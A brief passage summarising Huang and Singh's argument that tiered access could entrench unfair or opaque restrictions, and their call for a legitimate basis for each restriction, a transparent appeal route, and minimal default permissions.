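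Huang and Singh warn that tiers of access could entrench unfair or opaque restrictions. They call for a legitimate basis for each restriction, a transparent way to appeal, and default permissions that give each user only what they need.
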